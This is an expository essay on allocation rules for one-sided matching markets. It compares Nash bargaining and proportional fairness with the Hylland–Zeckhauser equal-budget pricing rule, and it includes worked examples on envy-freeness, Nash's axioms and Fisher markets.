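# Nash bargaining as an allocation rule in matching markets: proportional fairness and the loss of envy-freeness

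## Assigning one good to each agent by lottery

A one-sided matching market assigns indivisible goods to an equal number of people, one each, and only the people have preferences. Examples include a university assigning dormitory rooms and an employer assigning parking spaces. These markets don't use money, because payments would be impractical or because many people object to them on moral grounds, as they do with school places and donor kidneys. The organiser therefore needs a rule that turns preferences into an assignment. When people state their preferences as numbers, two competing rules are Nash bargaining, which picks the assignment with the largest product of utilities, and an older rule from Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979), which gives everyone the same budget of artificial money and sells the goods at common prices.

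### The market

There are n agents and n goods. Agent i has a non-negative utility u_ij for good j, and she cares only about which good she receives.

Suppose two students both want the larger of two rooms. Only one can have it, and their preferences give no reason to favour either, but a coin toss gives them equal chances. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) observe in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* that agents with the same preferences cannot all receive the same indivisible good, but a lottery can give them the same odds. Public bodies already use lotteries. In *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) mention oversubscribed schools, jury duty and the 50,000 permanent-residency visas that the United States awards by lot each year.

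A lottery over goods is a table whose entry x_ij is the probability that agent i receives good j. Every row sums to one because each agent receives exactly one good (the unit-demand constraint), and every column sums to one because each good goes to exactly one agent. Any table of non-negative numbers with these row and column sums is an allocation. Agent i judges it by her expected utility, the sum of u_ij × x_ij over all goods. A student who values the large room at 10 and the small one at 4, and has a 30% chance of the large one, has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

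Both rules compared here normally assume that people's preferences follow expected utility, which is contested. The assumption requires, among other things, that someone who prefers lottery x to lottery y also prefers a coin toss between x and a third lottery z to a coin toss between y and z. Experiments have found that people systematically violate this condition, most famously in the paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Becker and colleagues study what an organiser can still achieve without assuming expected utility.

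The assumption also determines what the utilities mean. An agent with utilities 10, 4 and 0 for three goods is indifferent between getting the middle good for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of the best good and a 60% chance of the worst. An agent with utilities 110, 104 and 100 would make the same choices between all such lotteries. Choices between lotteries therefore show the relative sizes of the gaps between an agent's utilities, but they don't determine the scale's zero or unit, neither of which Hylland and Zeckhauser needed to fix.

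### Carrying out the lottery

A table of shares gives each agent's odds, but it does not yet amount to a procedure for handing out goods. Take two agents and two goods:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Agent 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If each agent draws her good separately, both draw good 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and both draw good 2 with the same probability, so they draw the same good 42% of the time. A single lottery over complete matchings avoids this. With probability 0.3, agent 1 gets good 1 and agent 2 gets good 2; with probability 0.7, they get the opposite goods. Each agent then gets each good with the probability in her row, and each good goes to exactly one agent.

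By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any table of probabilities whose rows and columns each sum to one is a weighted average of matchings, with non-negative weights that sum to one. An organiser can therefore draw one matching using the weights as probabilities, and each agent will receive each good with the probability given in the table. Garrett Birkhoff proved the result in 1946, and John von Neumann gave another proof in 1953. Hylland and Zeckhauser devised their own procedure for the draw and learned of both proofs only from comments on an early version of their paper.

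A three-agent table from Becker and colleagues shows how to find the weights:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The process can start with any matching that uses only positive entries, such as b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and c to agent 3. Its smallest entry is 2/3, so this matching gets weight 2/3, and we subtract 2/3 from each of its three cells. The remaining entries allow a matching of a to agent 1, c to agent 2 and b to agent 3, with smallest entry 1/4. Subtracting 1/4 from each of its cells leaves 1/12 in each of three cells, which form the last matching. The weights 2/3, 1/4 and 1/12 sum to one. Every subtraction empties at least one cell, so the process must stop, and it cannot get stuck, because a non-empty table with equal row and column sums always contains another matching. Tröbst and Vazirani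 (2025), in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*, state that for n agents the number of matchings grows no faster than n² and that a computer can find them in polynomial time.

The draw gives each agent exactly the expected utility set by the table. An organiser can therefore treat the goods as if they were divisible, and only has to choose the table. Vazirani and Yannakakis (2020), in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, describe each good as one unit of "probability share" that the agents split among themselves.

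### Efficiency and fairness before the draw

An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and no one worse off. It is envy-free if no agent expects more utility from another agent's row of the table than from her own. Both definitions compare expected utilities, so they apply before the draw, or *ex ante*. An envy-free allocation therefore rules out envy of another agent's chances, but after the draw somebody will usually hold a good that somebody else wanted.

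A lottery can be inefficient when judged before the draw, even if every assignment it could produce is efficient afterwards. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe three people who must fill three jobs. Two of them value jobs A, B and C at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. If they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of each job, and their expected utilities are 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. Once the jobs are assigned, nobody can gain without someone else losing, since all three rank the jobs alike. But all three would have higher expected utilities, of 50, 50 and 80, if the third person took job B for certain and the other two tossed a coin for A, with the loser taking C.

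However, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal before the draw can produce only matchings that are Pareto-optimal after it. If one of these matchings could be improved, the organiser could move some probability from it to the improved matching, which would improve the allocation.

Choosing in random order, which economists call random serial dictatorship, can also leave one agent envying another's chances, even though everyone has the same chance of every place in the queue and takes her favourite among what is left. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Random Serial Dictatorship is $\sqrt{2}$-Envy-Free*. With one choice of numbers, agent A values goods a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, agent B values them at 0.9, 1 and 0, and agent C at 1, 0 and 0.9. Over the six possible orders, A receives a three times, b once and c twice, which gives her 0.65 on average. B receives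 b five times out of six, because nobody else puts b first, and A values B's chances at 0.75. Connor and colleagues also proved that no agent in any market values another's chances at more than √2 times her own.

The equal share, which gives each agent 1/n of every good, is envy-free in every market because all rows are identical. It is a useful benchmark for other allocations because it is what an agent would get if the organiser ignored preferences and assigned the goods at random. However, it is often wasteful. If two agents have different favourites, each has only an even chance of getting theirs, when both could get it for certain. In the market with three jobs, choosing in random order produced exactly the equal share, and every agent could do better.

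### What numbers convey that rankings do not

Many assignment procedures ask only for a ranking, and rankings are easier to collect. Tröbst and Vazirani illustrate the cost with two courses that have one free place each. Student A rates course 1 at 10 out of 10 and course 2 at 1. Student B rates them at 10 and 9. The rankings are identical, so an organiser who has nothing else can only toss a coin, and A then expects 5.5 and B expects 9.5. An organiser who has the ratings can give course 1 to A and course 2 to B, for utilities of 10 and 9. The total rises from 15 to 19. But B now envies A, since B values A's course at 10 and her own at 9. (The text of the paper has A envying B; its numbers give the reverse.)

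The example is a weaker argument for numerical utilities than it looks. B ends up slightly worse off than under the coin toss, and adding the ratings assumes that a point on A's scale is worth as much as a point on B's, which choices between lotteries cannot establish. With only two goods that both students rank the same way, any increase in one student's chance of course 1 reduces the other's chance by the same amount.

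With a third good, people can gain by trading chances. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, the third person gives up her chance of job A to avoid the risk of getting job C, while the other two give up their chance of job B, which they hardly value. All three are better off by their own valuations, and none envies another's new chances. The organiser could not have found this trade from rankings alone, because all three people rank the jobs the same way.

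The gain can be very large for some agents. Hosseini and Vazirani (2021), in *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets*, repeat an example in which 1% of the goods are of type 1, 97% of type 2 and 2% of type 3. All agents rank the types in that order, valuing type 1 at one and type 3 at zero. For 99% of the agents, type 2 is nearly as good as type 1, while for the remaining 1% it is nearly worthless. With 100 agents, the equal share gives the one unusual agent a utility of little more than 0.01. Her utility rises to 0.97 if she instead gets a 97% chance of the type 1 good and a 3% chance of a type 3 good, with the other agents splitting the rest equally. If the others' preference for type 1 over type 2 is slight enough, each of them also gains a little, and nobody envies anybody. Tröbst and Vazirani cite a 2017 result by Nicole Immorlica and colleagues showing that, in some markets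 where all n agents have the same ranking, an envy-free allocation improves on the equal share by multiplying every agent's utility by a factor that grows like the logarithm of n.

An organiser who knows only the agents' rankings can still avoid envy by using the Probabilistic Serial rule. Agents "eat" probability shares of their favourite remaining good, all at the same speed, until each has a total of one. The resulting allocation is envy-free for every set of utilities that fits the rankings. However, *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) describes a market in which a different envy-free allocation gives every agent strictly higher expected utility. The same is true in the three-job example, where three people with the same ranking eat A, then B, then C together and finish with an equal share of each.

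### Two agents who want the same good

The smallest market in which efficiency does not rule out any allocation has two agents and two goods. Agent 1 values the goods at 2 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 0. Tröbst and Vazirani use this market, and *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) uses nearly the same market, with agent 1's values at 3 and 2.

If agent 1's share of the first good is t, the row and column sums fix the other shares. Agent 1 has 1 − t of the second good, and agent 2 has 1 − t of the first good and t of the second. Agent 1's expected utility is 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t, and agent 2's is 1 − t. Raising t helps agent 1 and hurts agent 2 by the same amount, so every t from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal. Total utility is always 2, so neither Pareto-optimality nor maximising the total determines t.

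Envy-freeness holds only at t = 1/2, where the agents have equal shares. If t is below 1/2, agent 1 envies agent 2, because she values agent 2's shares at 2(1 − t) + t = 2 − t and her own at only 1 + t. If t is above 1/2, agent 2 envies agent 1, because she values agent 1's shares at t and her own at only 1 − t.

| t | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Agent 1 envies agent 2 |
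| 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Agent 1 envies agent 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Agent 2 envies agent 1 |

At t = 0 the two agents have equal utilities, but agent 1 gets the good that both like less, and she values agent 2's good at twice her own. Setting t = 1/2 gives both agents the same chance of getting each good, but agent 1's utility is then three times agent 2's. Any rule for choosing t therefore needs a justification.

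## The case for maximising the product of utilities

When two agents want the same good, an organiser needs a reason to prefer one division of the chances to another, and bargaining theory provides one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating in more than one way and asked how much each should expect to gain. He listed a few properties that a reasonable answer should have and proved that the only rule with all of them is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two people's gains.

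Nash's example was a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money and own nine objects between them. Each man values a collection of objects at the sum of the values he places on the individual objects.

| Object | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
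| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The product of the two gains is largest when Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up objects worth 8 to him and gets objects worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up objects worth 4 to him and gets objects worth 9, a gain of 5, so the product is 60.

Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so the total gain would be higher if Bill kept it. But keeping it would raise Bill's gain from 12 to 14 and lower Jack's from 5 to 4, so the product would fall from 60 to 56. The product rule weighs each change as a fraction of what the person is already gaining, so Jack's loss of a fifth outweighs Bill's increase of a sixth.

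### Turning a matching market into a bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the agents could reach by agreement, and a disagreement point, which gives the utility each agent would have without an agreement. Nash wrote about two people, but Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the same model for any number of agents.

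The feasible set must be convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this, because agents who could accept either of two agreements could also toss a coin between them. The set must also be compact (closed and bounded), so that some point in it has the largest product. At least one agreement must also make everyone better off than disagreement does.

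Hosseini and Vazirani proposed applying Nash's rule to matching markets. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Matching Markets via Nash Bargaining* (Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani, 2021) describes the simplest version. Each allocation produces a list of n expected utilities, one for each agent, and the feasible set contains all such lists. The set is convex because the average of two allocations is also an allocation, and it gives each agent the average of her two utilities. The disagreement point is zero for every agent.

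This leaves a small gap, because every agent in a matching market must receive a good, and it may be impossible for all of them to have zero utility. If agent 1 values the two goods at 2 and 1 and agent 2 values them at 1 and 0, the possible utilities form a line segment from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which does not include (0, 0). The usual remedy is to let agents throw utility away, which makes the feasible set a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Each added point is worse for at least one agent, and better for neither, than some point on the segment, so the point with the largest product does not change.

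### Nash's four axioms

Nash's theorem concerns rules that choose one point from the feasible set of every bargaining problem. In modern form, it uses four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen point is always Pareto-optimal.
- Symmetry: if the agents could trade places in any way without changing the feasible set or the disagreement point, they all get the same utility.
- Invariance to rescaling: multiplying all of one agent's utilities by a positive number multiplies her utility at the chosen point by that number and leaves everyone else's utility alone.
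- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen point, and the disagreement point stays the same, the choice stays the same.

Nash justified Pareto optimality by each person's wish to get as much as possible, and symmetry by assuming that both people bargain equally well. In his 1950 paper, he built invariance to rescaling into his account of utility instead of listing it as an axiom, since people's choices between lotteries do not determine a unit of utility.

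Kıbrıs illustrates invariance with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get zero if the talks fail. The product rule sets t at 1/2. Doubling the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) doesn't change its preferences, and the product rule still sets t at 1/2, but a rule that equalised the two sides' gains would move the tariff from 1/2 to 2/3. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, quotes a textbook's conclusion that Nash's solution doesn't compare one person's utility with another's. This is useful in a matching market, where the organiser has no basis for such comparisons.

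Independence needs more defence, and Nash defended it in two ways. In 1950 he argued that two people who regard an outcome as the fair bargain should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other outcomes, provided the fair bargain remains available. Their promise shrinks the feasible set but should not change the solution. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which extended the theory to situations where people can make threats, Nash (1953) explained the axiom geometrically. He wrote that it makes the solution depend only on the shape of the feasible set's boundary near the solution, however small a piece of the boundary one considers. University lecture slides of the same title (2010) quote the passage.

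### Why only the product rule satisfies all four

The proof works for any number of agents. With the disagreement point at zero, as in a matching market, let w be the feasible point with the largest product of utilities, where agent i has utility w_i. This point is unique. If two different points shared the largest product, the point halfway between them would also be feasible and would have a larger product, because the average of two different positive numbers exceeds the square root of their product.

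Now take any other feasible point v and move a small fraction ε of the way from w towards v. The feasible set is convex, so the new point is feasible too. Agent i's utility changes from w_i to w_i + ε(v_i − w_i), which is a proportional change of ε(v_i − w_i)/w_i. When changes are very small, the proportional change in a product is the sum of the proportional changes in its factors. If that sum were positive, a small enough step would increase the product, which is impossible because w already maximises it. Therefore

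Σ (v_i − w_i)/w_i ≤ 0, or equivalently Σ v_i/w_i ≤ n.

Next, we divide each agent's utilities by her own w_i. The point w becomes (1, 1, …, 1), and the inequality becomes Σ v_i ≤ n. Every feasible point therefore lies in the set of non-negative utilities that sum to at most n. For two agents, this set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and for more agents it is the higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex.

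Suppose that some rule satisfies all four axioms, and apply it to the simplex. All agents could trade places there without changing anything, so symmetry gives them equal utilities. Pareto optimality requires the utilities to add up to n, so each agent gets exactly 1. The rescaled feasible set lies inside the simplex and contains the point (1, 1, …, 1), so by independence the rule must choose that point from the feasible set as well. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1, …, 1) back into w. The rule therefore chooses the point with the largest product, whatever the problem. (Nash's own proof, for two people, enclosed the feasible set in a square instead.)

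The product rule satisfies the axioms. Raising one agent's utility without lowering another's raises the product, so the maximiser is Pareto-optimal. If the feasible set stays the same when agents swap utilities, then swapping any two agents' utilities at the maximiser gives a feasible point with the same product. Since there is only one maximiser, all the agents must have equal utilities there. Rescaling one agent's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so it does not change which is largest. Finally, the point with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains it.

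The theorem needs Pareto optimality, because a rule that always chose the disagreement point would satisfy the other axioms. Dropping symmetry gives what Kıbrıs calls weighted Nash rules, which raise each agent's gain to a power before multiplying. An organiser could, for example, favour students with seniority by giving their gains larger powers.

### Proportional fairness

Each term of Σ (v_i − w_i)/w_i is one agent's percentage gain or loss when the allocation changes. The inequality therefore means that no feasible change from w makes these percentages sum to more than zero, which is the definition of proportional fairness.

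Conversely, suppose a feasible point w satisfies the inequality for every feasible v. The ratios v_i/w_i then average at most 1. Non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 cannot have a product above 1, so no v has a larger product than w. Someone who accepts proportional fairness as a standard must therefore accept the product rule, even if she rejects Nash's axioms.

The term "proportional fairness" comes from work on communication networks, where many users share links of limited capacity. Massoulié (2007), in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, credits Frank Kelly with introducing the criterion. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied algorithms that generalise a simple scheme in which a user's sending rate rises in steady steps and falls by a proportion when the network is congested. They proved that the rates are stable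 around a proportionally fair optimum.

Massoulié describes a small network with two links, each with a capacity of 1. One type of user needs only link 1, another needs only link 2, and a third needs both at once. With one user of each type, three common rules give these rates:

| Rule | User of link 1 | User of link 2 | User of both links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest product | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
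| Largest minimum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The user of both links takes up twice as much capacity as each of the other two users for the same rate. Maximising the total gives her nothing, and maximising the minimum ignores how much her use reduces the others' rates. The product rule gives her half the rate of each other user. Moving from the product rule's rates to equal rates would raise her rate by 50% and lower each of the other two by 25%, so the percentage changes sum to zero. All three rules belong to a family, introduced by Mo and Walrand, in which a parameter α controls how strongly the rule favours those who have little. Setting α to 0 gives the total and setting it to 1 gives the product, while the minimum is the limit as α tends to infinity.

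Network engineers had used Nash's theory before Kelly's work. Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris (1991), in *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control*, proposed the product of users' performance measures as a fair objective for telecommunications, citing Nash's axioms. Kelly gave a different justification. A network's operator does not know how much each user values a faster connection, but can let users choose their own weights and then maximise the weighted sum of the logarithms of their rates. If the users choose suitable weights, this maximises total utility. Kelly's justification does not carry over to a matching market whose organiser asks people for their utilities directly, so the argument for the product there has to rest on the axioms or on the appeal of proportional fairness itself. Massoulié notes that the axioms lead to the same rule when utility is a linear function of the rate,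 and expected utility is also linear in an agent's shares.

### Finding the allocation

To apply the rule, an organiser can maximise the sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In the matching market of Panageas and colleagues, the problem is to choose shares x_ij that maximise

Σ_i log(Σ_j u_ij x_ij)

subject to three conditions: each agent's shares sum to one, the shares of each good sum to one, and no share is negative.

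The logarithm is concave, meaning that each further unit of utility adds less to it than the unit before. An agent's expected utility is linear in her shares, so the sum of the logarithms is a concave function of the table. The conditions are linear, so the allowed tables form a convex set. Maximising a concave function over a convex set is a convex program, in which an allocation that no small change can improve is the best of all. An algorithm can therefore search by small improvements without getting stuck at a worse allocation. Hosseini and Vazirani make this a central part of their case for the rule, since standard methods solve such programs to any desired precision in polynomial time.

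The solution determines every agent's utility, because only one feasible point has the largest product. It may not determine the shares, since different tables can give all agents the same utilities. Consider three agents and three goods:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent C | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Giving a to A, b to B and c to C gives everyone a utility of 1 and maximises the product. If C took some probability of good a in place of good c, she would gain half a unit of utility for each unit of probability, while A and B together would lose a whole unit. The three agents' percentage changes in utility would therefore sum to less than zero. A and B value a and b equally, so giving each of them an even chance of either good leaves the product unchanged. But it reduces C's envy. If A gets good a for certain, C values A's share at 1.5 times her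 own, whereas with even chances she values A's and B's shares at 1.25 times her own. An organiser who uses the product rule can thus sometimes reduce envy by choosing among the tables that tie for the largest product.

### The result for two agents who want the same good

In the two-agent market, the agents' utilities are 1 + t and 1 − t, where t is agent 1's share of good 1. The product is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², which is largest at t = 0. Agent 2 then gets good 1 for certain, agent 1 gets good 2, and each has a utility of 1.

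Moving from t = 0 to the equal split would raise agent 1's utility from 1 to 1.5 and lower agent 2's from 1 to 0.5. These changes of +50% and −50% sum to zero, which proportional fairness allows. Moving from the equal split to t = 0 would reduce agent 1's utility by a third and double agent 2's, so the percentage changes would sum to about +67%. The equal split is therefore not proportionally fair.

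Agent 2 does so well because good 2 is worth nothing to her, while it is worth 1 to agent 1. Any small increase in the probability of getting good 1 is therefore a larger fraction of agent 2's utility than of agent 1's, until t reaches 0. However, the agents' utilities differ only by a constant, so they would make the same choices between all lotteries, and the result depends on setting the disagreement point at zero for both.

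### The objection to independence

Economists have disputed independence more than the other three axioms. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) summarises the complaint that the axiom requires the outcome to stay the same even when removing options changes the balance of bargaining power.

To illustrate this with the two-agent market, suppose first that both agents value good 1 at 2 and good 2 at 0. With free disposal, their feasible set is the triangle from the proof, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and symmetry gives them a utility of 1 each. In the actual market, agent 2 cannot get more than 1, so the top of the triangle is missing. By independence, removing these outcomes does not change the solution, which stays at (1, 1). Agent 2 now gets her maximum utility, while agent 1 gets 1 out of a possible 2.

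*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) characterises a different rule for two people. It measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most she could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement, and it makes the two fractions equal and as large as possible. In the two-agent market it chooses t = 1/3, with utilities of 4/3 and 2/3, so each agent gets two-thirds of her maximum.

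As Kıbrıs explains, Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that an agent not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other agent's maximum gain stays the same. The product rule violates this axiom. Suppose the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1.4, 0.6) and (2, 0), so that the largest product is at (1.4, 0.6). Adding the point (1, 1), and everything between it and the old set, produces the feasible set of the two-agent market. Neither agent's maximum changes, but the product rule now chooses (1, 1), which lowers agent 1's utility from 1.4 to 1. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both agents gain slightly, moving from about (1.27, 0.64) to (1.33, 0.67). The choice between the two rules depends on which of the two axioms one accepts. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*,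 notes that among rules satisfying versions of the other three axioms, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

Defenders of the product rule reply that any rule that scores every outcome by a fixed formula and picks the highest score automatically satisfies independence, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein has pointed out. An organiser who believes that one allocation is better than another has no obvious reason to change her mind because a third has become impossible. The objection to independence is stronger when the rule is used to predict bargaining, because the outcomes that someone could hold out for may well affect what she gets.

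Rejecting independence removes only one of the arguments for the product rule. In 1988, Terje Lensberg characterised the rule using a consistency condition instead. If some agents leave with the utilities that the rule gave them, applying it again to those who remain must not change what they get. The product rule satisfies this condition because, when some factors are fixed, maximising the whole product means maximising the product of the rest.

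The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives every agent the same fraction of their maximum utility, works less well with more than two agents. Suppose agents A and B value only good a and agent C values only good c, each at 1. The product rule gives A and B an even chance of a and gives c to C for certain. A and B cannot both get more than half of their maximum, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also limits C to half of hers, even though nobody else wants c. An organiser could avoid this waste by raising C's utility in a further step, but the fractions would then no longer be equal.

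A deeper objection is that Nash never meant his axioms as standards of fairness. *Fair Bargains*, a paper on distributive justice and Nash's theory, accepts that independence is a plausible requirement of rational choice by one person but doubts that it is a compelling requirement of fair arbitration. It quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought that people who read the axioms as criteria for fair arbitration had misunderstood Nash's purpose. Nash did use the words "fair bargain" in 1950, but he meant the bargain that two rational people of equal skill would agree to.

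Nash also tried to derive the same outcome from the negotiation itself. His 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which RAND published, already describes a model of the negotiating process alongside the axioms. Later work strengthened this approach with a game, described by Kıbrıs, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a good until one accepts. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986 that as the players become more patient, the game's outcome approaches Nash's solution.

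These results support the rule as a description of bargaining between two people. They give less support for using it to assign dormitory rooms to students who never negotiate with each other and could not carry out a threat to walk away. For an organiser assigning those rooms, proportional fairness is the more direct argument, since it concerns the allocation itself. She would still have to accept that a 50% gain for one student offsets a 50% loss for another, even if the student who loses started with the worse room.

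### Why symmetry does not prevent envy

Symmetry requires equal utilities only when permuting the agents leaves the feasible set unchanged. The two-agent market does not meet this condition, even after rescaling, so the axiom affects its outcome only through the triangle in the proof.

An agent can envy another even when their utilities are equal. All four axioms concern only the utilities that agents can reach, not the goods that produce them. Kıbrıs calls this feature welfarism and notes that it has attracted criticism. If both agents value good 1 at 2 and good 2 at 0, giving each an even chance of each good yields utilities of (1, 1), and neither envies the other. If agent 1 values the goods at 2 and 1 and agent 2 values them at 1 and 0, giving good 2 to agent 1 and good 1 to agent 2 also yields (1, 1), but agent 1 envies agent 2 because good 1 would give agent 1 a utility of 2. We therefore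 cannot tell from the utilities alone whether an agent envies another. Hosseini and Vazirani acknowledge that their approach sacrifices envy-freeness, which the Hylland–Zeckhauser rule guarantees.

The product rule prevents envy between two agents with the same utilities for the goods. Swapping their allocations would leave the product unchanged, and the rule determines every agent's utility uniquely, so the two must be equally well off. Since they also value any allocation equally, neither envies the other. The rule is invariant to rescaling, so the same holds if one agent's utilities are a fixed multiple of the other's.

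## The case for equal budgets and common prices

Another idea of fairness is that all agents should have the same purchasing power. The organiser gives each agent the same amount of artificial money, which is worthless outside the market, and sets one price for each good for everyone. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen use the example of two food banks that must share a donation. Prices have to be high enough that both food banks can get their favourite affordable bundle at once, and low enough that no food is left over. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

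### Buying without a limit on quantity

The simplest version is the linear Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher. It has n agents and one unit each of any number of divisible goods. Each agent has one unit of money and may hold any quantity of goods, unlike in a matching market. Her utility is the sum of u_ij × x_ij, as in a matching market. Prices and an allocation form an equilibrium if each agent has the best bundle she can afford, all agents spend their whole budgets, and every good is fully sold.

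An equilibrium with equal budgets is always envy-free. Every agent has the same budget and faces the same prices, so she could have afforded anyone else's bundle. She chose her own, so she does not prefer another. The argument doesn't need linear utilities. *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory* (Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia, 2025) gives it for general preferences.

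With linear utilities, an agent spends all her money on the goods that give her the most utility per unit of money, u_ij/p_j. In the earlier two-agent market, agent 1 values the goods at 2 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 0. If good 1 costs 4/3 and good 2 costs 2/3, agent 1 gets 1.5 units of utility per unit of money from either good, so she is willing to buy both. Agent 2 wants only good 1, and her budget of 1 buys 3/4 of it. Agent 1 buys the remaining quarter for 1/3 and all of good 2 for 2/3.

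| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Money spent | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4/3 | 2/3 | | |
| Agent 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agent 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, the same as her own. Agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at only 1/4, so neither envies the other.

### Why this equilibrium has the largest product

The same allocation maximises the product of utilities. If agent 1 has all of good 2 and a share a of good 1, the product is (2a + 1)(1 − a), which is largest at a = 1/4. Equal-budget pricing maximises the product of utilities in every linear Fisher market. The proof uses a convex program that Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published in 1959. It maximises the same sum of logarithms as the program for the matching market, but it only limits the total share of each good to at most one, without limiting the total each agent receives. Panageas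 and colleagues use this program to show that Nash bargaining and equal-budget pricing are the same rule in this market. The reasoning below assumes that every agent wants at least one good and that each good is wanted by at least one agent.

In the allocation that maximizes the product of utilities, let w_i be agent i's utility. Moving a tiny amount ε of good j from agent i to agent k would raise k's utility by a proportion ε × u_kj/w_k and lower i's by ε × u_ij/w_i. Under proportional fairness, these changes cannot sum to more than zero, so anyone who holds some of good j must have the highest ratio u_ij/w_i for that good. This ratio can serve as the price p_j.

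At these prices, agent i's bundle costs Σ p_j x_ij = Σ u_ij x_ij/w_i = w_i/w_i = 1, which is her budget. Since p_j is at least u_ij/w_i, no good gives her more than w_i units of utility per unit of money. Her budget therefore cannot buy her more utility than the w_i she already has, so the allocation and the prices form an equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose agent i has utility w_i in an equilibrium. No good gives her more than w_i per unit of money, or she would have spent everything on that good. If another allocation gives her utility v_i, her new bundle costs at least v_i/w_i at the equilibrium prices. Together the new bundles cost at most the total price of the goods, which is n because the agents spend n units of money. Therefore Σ v_i/w_i ≤ n. This inequality defines proportional fairness, so the equilibrium has the largest product of utilities.

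The price of a good is the proportional gain in utility its buyers get from each additional unit. In the two-agent market, the utilities are 1.5 and 0.75, so good 1 is worth 2/1.5 = 4/3 to agent 1 and 1/0.75 = 4/3 to agent 2. Good 2 is worth 1/1.5 = 2/3 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2.

In this market, any argument for one rule is also an argument for the other. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, defend the equal-incomes rule partly because agents never lose when there is more to share. They also argue that the allocation should not change when an agent changes her stated value for a good she receives neither before nor after the change. For example, agent 2 could raise her value for good 2 from 0 to 0.4 without affecting the allocation, because the good would be worth 0.4/0.75 ≈ 0.53 to her, which is less than its price of 2/3.

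### The Hylland–Zeckhauser rule

The equilibrium in the two-agent market gives agent 1 a total of 1.25 units and agent 2 only 0.75. These totals cannot be probabilities in a market where each agent must receive exactly one good. Hylland and Zeckhauser kept the equal budgets and common prices but required each agent to buy exactly one unit of probability in total. In their rule, a table of shares x_ij and non-negative prices p_j form an equilibrium if:

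- each agent's shares sum to one, and the shares of each good sum to one;
- each agent's bundle costs at most 1;
- no other bundle of exactly one unit that costs at most 1 gives the agent a higher expected utility;
- among the bundles that give her this highest utility, hers is one of the cheapest.

The agents only report their utilities, and the organiser calculates the prices and buys the best bundle for each of them.

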